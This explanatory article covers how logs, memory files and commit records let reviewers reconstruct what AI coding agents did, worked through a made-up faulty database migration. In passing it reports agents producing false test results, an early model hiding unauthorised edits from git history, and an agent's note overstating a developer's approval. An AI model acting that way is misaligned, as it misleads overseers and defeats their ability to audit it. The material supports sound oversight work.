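If Claude asks to run the invoicing project's integration tests, the harness passes the request to the sandbox through one general function, `execute(name, input)`, which returns text. The harness writes events to the log with `emitEvent(id, event)` as it goes, and gives the result to Claude.

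If the sandbox crashes during the tests, the harness reports a failed tool call, and Claude can retry in a new sandbox. If the harness itself crashes, a replacement starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event, without needing anything from the failed harness.

A crash could still leave a gap in the log. If the harness fails after the sandbox has changed a database but before the result reaches the log, neither the new harness nor a reviewer can tell from the log whether the change went through, so they would have to check the database.

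Anthropic built this design mainly for reliability and speed. Claude no longer has to wait for a container before it starts work, which cut the median time to its first output by roughly 60 percent. The benefit to auditors is largely a by-product. Using the same log for crash recovery may help keep it complete, because missing events would also make recovery unreliable.

The sandbox also has no access to login tokens. The service uses a repository's token to set up the copy of the code, and keeps other credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. Anthropic did this so that a prompt injection couldn't steal the tokens and start new sessions with them. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox should also protect the log, because the agent has no log file there to edit and can't access the service that stores the log unless somebody gives it a key.

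### Reading back what compaction removed

The original events stay in the log after compaction, and the harness can retrieve a chosen stretch of them with `getEvents()`. The harness can continue from where it last stopped reading or fetch the events that led up to a particular action.

If a summary drops a developer's instruction not to delete any invoices yet, the exact words are still in the log. This helps a reviewer more reliably than it helps the agent, because a reviewer investigating a deletion knows to look for an instruction about deletions, while an agent that has lost the instruction may have no reason to search for it.

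Each event's type also shows which side sent it. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the customer's application sends events whose names begin with `user.`, such as instructions and approvals, and the service sends back events about the agent and the session. A reviewer can therefore distinguish a person's request from Claude's later account of it.

Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows a timeline for each thread of work and a transcript that includes Claude's thinking and the inputs and results of its tool calls. Only people with the Developer or Admin role can open the viewer, but they can download the events for someone else. OpenAI offers similar session logs for its agents and lets customers export the traces in a standard format.

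An append-only log can still be deleted. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists deletion as an option for customers, and *Managed Agents*, an unofficial copy of a guide to the service, says that deleting a session permanently removes its event history. Archiving makes the session read-only instead, so it is the better choice for any session that someone might later need to explain.

GitHub's Copilot development kit keeps its log on disk. According to GitHub's *streaming events*, the kit saves complete messages and tool results but discards the fragments it streams to the screen. Each event points to the previous one, which helps a reader notice a missing event. But anyone who can edit the file may be able to change an event's contents.

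### What the log can't explain

In announcing its multi-agent features, Anthropic claims that the Console shows "which agent did what, in what order, and why". The log is good evidence of what each agent did and in what order, but its only evidence of why is the text that Claude wrote while working.

That text is valuable, as the Hugging Face case showed, but the agent under review wrote it. A model can give a sensible reason for a choice when something else in its context caused that choice, so an accurate log of the stated reason doesn't show that the reason is true.

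The harness records exactly what it receives, so the log can contain false test results, like the ones some of OpenAI's agents produced in July. A reviewer who doubts an important result has to rerun the test somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Springdrift, an agent built around its own records

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an experimental agent that runs continuously and keeps its whole memory in append-only files. It has ten stores for things such as tasks, facts, email, and past problems with their solutions. The system works out the current state by replaying the entries in order, so a reviewer can stop the replay at an earlier date and see what the agent had stored then.

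The system divides the agent's work into cycles, each starting with an input such as a message or a scheduled job. It logs every model call, tool call, safety decision and handover to a helper agent. Brady gives the example of a cycle from 28 March in which the agent made six model calls and five tool calls in 56 seconds, and reports that the logs alone were enough to reconstruct it. However, Brady says that in this cycle the agent diagnosed a fault in its own telemetry, and elsewhere dates that diagnosis to 15 March. Brady plans to release redacted logs, which should show the correct date.

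Finding an old entry doesn't always reveal how much it influenced the agent. Springdrift gives each fact a confidence value that declines with age:

*c*ₜ = *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *c*₀ is the starting confidence, *t* is the fact's age and *h* is the half-life, 30 days by default. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.80 falls to about 0.58 after 14 days. A reviewer has to calculate the confidence for the day of the decision, since today's value would be lower.

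Housekeeping also changes what the agent can recall. It merges similar cases, removes old failures that have low confidence and no note about what to avoid, and settles conflicts between facts in favour of the one with higher confidence. Brady also says that normal operation never changes or deletes a record. Both can be true if housekeeping only adds entries that hide older ones. An auditor should therefore read the underlying files, because the hidden entries may include failures, which are among the things most worth investigating.

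For one kind of decision, Springdrift does record exact grounds. Before the agent acts, a safety gate can rate the action on several features and combine the ratings into a score:

*D′* = Σ(importance × magnitude) / maximum possible total

In Brady's example of an email that would have sent internal web addresses and system details to an outsider, the total is 64 out of 125, a score of 0.51. This is above the limit of 0.50, so the gate blocks the email. Anyone can repeat the sum, and a fixed set of rules then resolves conflicts and lists each rule it applied. But the ratings often come from a language model, which still has to judge how serious each problem is.

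The deployment also exposed a flaw that could mislead a reviewer about who made a decision. Helper agents had a tool for asking the operator questions, but their text entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. The main agent noticed strange patterns in the conversation and worked out the cause, which Brady confirmed before replacing the tool. An append-only log would have permanently attributed those messages to the operator.

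The evidence for Springdrift is very limited. Brady ran one copy for one operator over 23 days, 19 of them active, and picked five episodes from the log as illustrations. The formal tests measured how well it retrieves past cases and whether its rules contradict one another. None tested whether reviewers find the cause of a failure sooner, or more often, with these logs than without them. Brady acknowledges that the episodes are anecdotal and that no test isolated what each part of the system contributes.

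### Linking a conversation to a commit

A reviewer usually starts from a line of code and wants to find the conversation behind it. Developers can record some of that history by hand in the commit message. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code* suggests an optional `Generated-by` line that names the tool. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (spinellis.gr, 2026) proposes a longer set of headers, including each prompt and a short account of the agent's response. The usefulness of both depends on what the committer or the agent includes.

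The command-line tool Entire and the git extension Git AI collect the information automatically. Agent Trace is a proposed format that different tools could share.

| | Link to the code | Where the conversation is | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire | An identifier in the commit message | Usually a separate branch in git | A merge that rewrites the message |
| Git AI | A note attached to the commit, listing the lines each session wrote | Outside git | An edit by a tool it doesn't recognise |
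| Agent Trace | A record of line ranges | An optional web address | Left to each tool |

Entire saves a checkpoint whenever the developer or the agent commits. Each checkpoint contains the prompts, transcript, tool calls and changed files, and shows which lines came from the agent. One session can produce many checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. Scarlett (2026), writing for the company, points out that colleagues can inspect how a change came about once the checkpoints are on a shared server.

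The company's promise of a record "with nothing lost" can fail in several ways. Entire's *Checkpoints* explains that the hooks may fail or not be in place when a session starts, so developers can attach a missed session afterwards. If the checkpoint server is unreachable, Entire prints a warning and lets the code go ahead without the checkpoint. GitLab, a code-hosting service, also drops the identifier by default when it combines several commits into one. A commit without a checkpoint may therefore still be an agent's work.

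After each edit or shell command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, this covers files that a command generates, so if an agent runs a command that creates a database migration, Git AI links the new file to the session and to that command. Rebasing and similar operations replace old commits with new ones, so Git AI copies its notes to the new commits.

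According to the same changelog, Git AI had earlier failed silently when several coding agents renamed their editing tools or added new ones. It missed edits made with those tools until its developers updated it, so an agent could have written an unmarked line from one of those periods.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) sets out a shared format for recording which lines of code an AI wrote. To trace a line, a reviewer uses git to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the record for that commit and finds the range that includes the line. The record can name the model and link to the conversation. But the link is optional, so a tool could follow the specification and still leave the reviewer with no conversation to read. The shortest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file.

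The Agent Trace format is also unfinished. Its rules require version numbers with two parts, such as 1.0, but its examples use 0.1.0 and would fail that check. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams and rates the format as something to assess.

### Who decided on the faulty migration

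A made-up case shows how these records fit together. The invoicing team now runs its agents in Managed Agents and tracks their work in Beads. In session 14, an agent writes a migration, a script that changes a database, to convert invoice totals to whole cents. It then runs the script on the live database. A week later, an accountant finds thousands of totals that are one cent too low. This line is at fault:

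```sql
UPDATE invoices SET total_cents = trunc(total * 100);
```

The old totals were floating-point numbers, so 19.99 × 100 came out as 1998.9999999999998, and `trunc` cut that to 1998. `round` would have given 1999. A reviewer wants to know who chose `trunc` and why.

The reviewer starts with git, which contains the faulty line, the time of the commit and the author's name, "invoice-agent". The name is weak evidence of who made the commit, because the committer can set it to anything. Git also has no record of the script running on the live database.

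The reviewer finds in Beads that a developer created the task, which was to store amounts in whole cents. So a person chose the goal, but the task doesn't mention truncating. The agent's closing note adds only that the unit tests pass.

The agent's memory store contains a more specific reason:

```
Convert money to cents with trunc(). Developer agreed in session 9.
```

Ding and colleagues distinguish a stored item's provenance (where it came from) from its authority (what permits it to influence an action). This note gives a source for the agreement, but it does not show that the developer had agreed to truncate real invoices.

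The team's own script saves a transcript with each commit, much as Entire does. In the transcript, the agent reads the note, considers `round` and decides against it because of the note. This is good evidence that the note mattered, although it is still the agent's account. The agent ran the migration 40 minutes after the commit, so the saved transcript doesn't cover it.

For the rest, the reviewer opens the session log. These are the relevant events, in simplified form:

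```
871  agent.tool_use           make migrate DB=production
872  session.status_idle      waiting for an answer to 871
873  user.tool_confirmation   allow 871
874  result of 871            41,208 rows updated
```

Anthropic ties each confirmation to one tool call, so the reviewer can tell that somebody approved this exact command. The approval came through the team's own application, which recorded the release manager as the signed-in user.

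The reviewer then opens the log of session 9, where the developer wrote that truncating was fine for the sample data. When the agent saved the note, it left out that this applied only to the sample data.

The reviewer can now give a fairly complete answer. The developer decided to store whole cents. The agent decided to truncate, relying on a note that overstated what the developer had said. The release manager allowed the script to run. The log doesn't show whether the release manager had read the script, so the reviewer has to ask.

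If the team had deleted session 9, the reviewer could have traced the fault only as far as the note, which can outlast the conversation it came from. The reviewer would probably have concluded that the developer had approved the fault.

| Record | Who writes it | Can the agent alter it? | How long it lasts | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | The agent or a developer | Yes, unless the server blocks rewriting | As long as the team keeps the history | Which code somebody committed |
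| Beads task | Agents and people | Yes | Until a clean-up | What the task asked for |
| Memory note | The agent | Yes, but the service keeps earlier versions | Until deletion; old versions may go after 30 days | What later sessions could read |
| Transcript saved with a commit | A script or hook | Often, if the agent can write to the repository | Until somebody removes it | The conversation up to the commit |
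| Managed Agents session log | Anthropic's harness | Not from the sandbox, by design | Until somebody deletes the session | Which calls, results and approvals the harness handled |

The database server may also keep a log of which accounts connected and what they changed. Teams should keep that log if they can, because neither the agent nor its harness writes it.

### Why agreement between records can mislead

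In the migration case, the commit, the closing note and the memory note all fit together. That adds little confidence because the same agent wrote all three. If three independent records each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong on some point, the chance that all three were wrong would be:

0.1³ = 0.001

If one agent wrote all three from the same mistaken belief, the chance would still be about 10 percent, and reading more of the agent's notes wouldn't lower it.

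An agent may also alter the history deliberately. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that an early version of the model had tried to keep unauthorised edits out of git's change history. Teams can make tampering harder by sending commits to a server that blocks agents from rewriting old ones. This protects commits once they reach the server, but it can't show whether the commit messages are accurate or reveal changes the agent never committed.

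Entire's checkpoints have a similar limit, because its command-line tool has a command to clean up session data and each developer can turn off recording in a personal settings file. These options are sensible for a tool that helps colleagues understand one another's work. A team that needs evidence against an uncooperative agent or employee should copy the records somewhere neither can delete them.

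### More log than one person can read

Reading the full log of a single agent could take hours a day. Springdrift wrote 24,035 entries to its cycle log in 19 active days, or about 1,265 a day. At ten seconds per entry, its operator would need about three and a half hours a day to read them all.

Reading only the safety gate's warnings wouldn't have helped much, because the gate rejected or modified actions 1,802 times, about 95 times a day. Brady attributes the high rate to limits that were still changing during development, and a settled system should produce fewer warnings.

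Reading a random sample takes less time but misses a lot. If 2 percent of sessions contain a serious problem and a reviewer reads 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

About two times out of three, the reviewer would find nothing. It makes more sense to read everything around actions that are hard to undo, such as changes to a live database, and to sample the rest at random. In the migration case, a reviewer following that rule would have reached event 871 on the first day.

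If the release manager sees dozens of requests a day, an "allow" event in the log may show only that somebody pressed a button. The application could display the script beside each request and record which version it displayed. A reviewer would then know what was on the screen, though not how carefully the manager read it.

Reviewers can use models for part of the reading. Entire can have Claude summarise each session's aims, results and open questions, and Git AI has an early test version of a command that lets a coding agent search and grade transcripts in bulk. Like automated monitors, both can help a reviewer decide where to look. But a summary can leave out a remark that matters, such as the developer's mention of sample data, so the reviewer should still open the original events before blaming anyone.

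### Privacy, storage and who holds the record

A single agent needs little storage. Springdrift's files took up 41.3 MB over the 23 days, or roughly 650 MB a year at that rate. Coding agents that read large files and test logs could produce far more, and Brady hasn't tested how the system copes as its files keep growing. Transcripts stored in git can also take up space on every computer that downloads them.

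Privacy is the harder problem, because a full log contains whatever the agent saw. Entire warns that anyone can read the transcripts if the repository is public, and describes its automatic removal of passwords and keys as "best-effort". Temporary branches may contain secrets that Entire hasn't removed. A team can send the checkpoints to a separate private repository. If a key leaks, the team has to revoke it, since deleting the transcript won't delete copies that other people have made.

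Git AI keeps sessions out of git and says it scans and redacts them before storing them. On its hosted platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. This prevents managers from browsing developers' conversations, but a reviewer may need the cooperation of the person whose work is under review. A fair compromise would give a named reviewer access for a stated reason and record each use.

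Companies that sell coding agents are also buying tools that record what agents do. Git AI announces on its website that it is now part of OpenAI. The Tribune's *OpenAI to acquire developer tools firm Pierre to expand Codex capabilities* reported in November that OpenAI had agreed to buy Pierre, whose products include a service for storing code and its history. OpenAI says it wants to connect the code that companies release with the decisions their teams made.

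That could make audits much easier, since one system would have the code, the conversation and the approval. It would also give the agent's maker control over evidence about its own product. A customer who expects a dispute with that company at some point should regularly export the logs and keep a copy.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under a delay agreed in 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

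The Act doesn't list writing software as a high-risk use, so these duties normally don't apply to an ordinary coding agent. Helping to build a recruitment system doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, although the recruitment system will need logs. The duties could apply if a company used an agent's records to evaluate its developers, because the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers.
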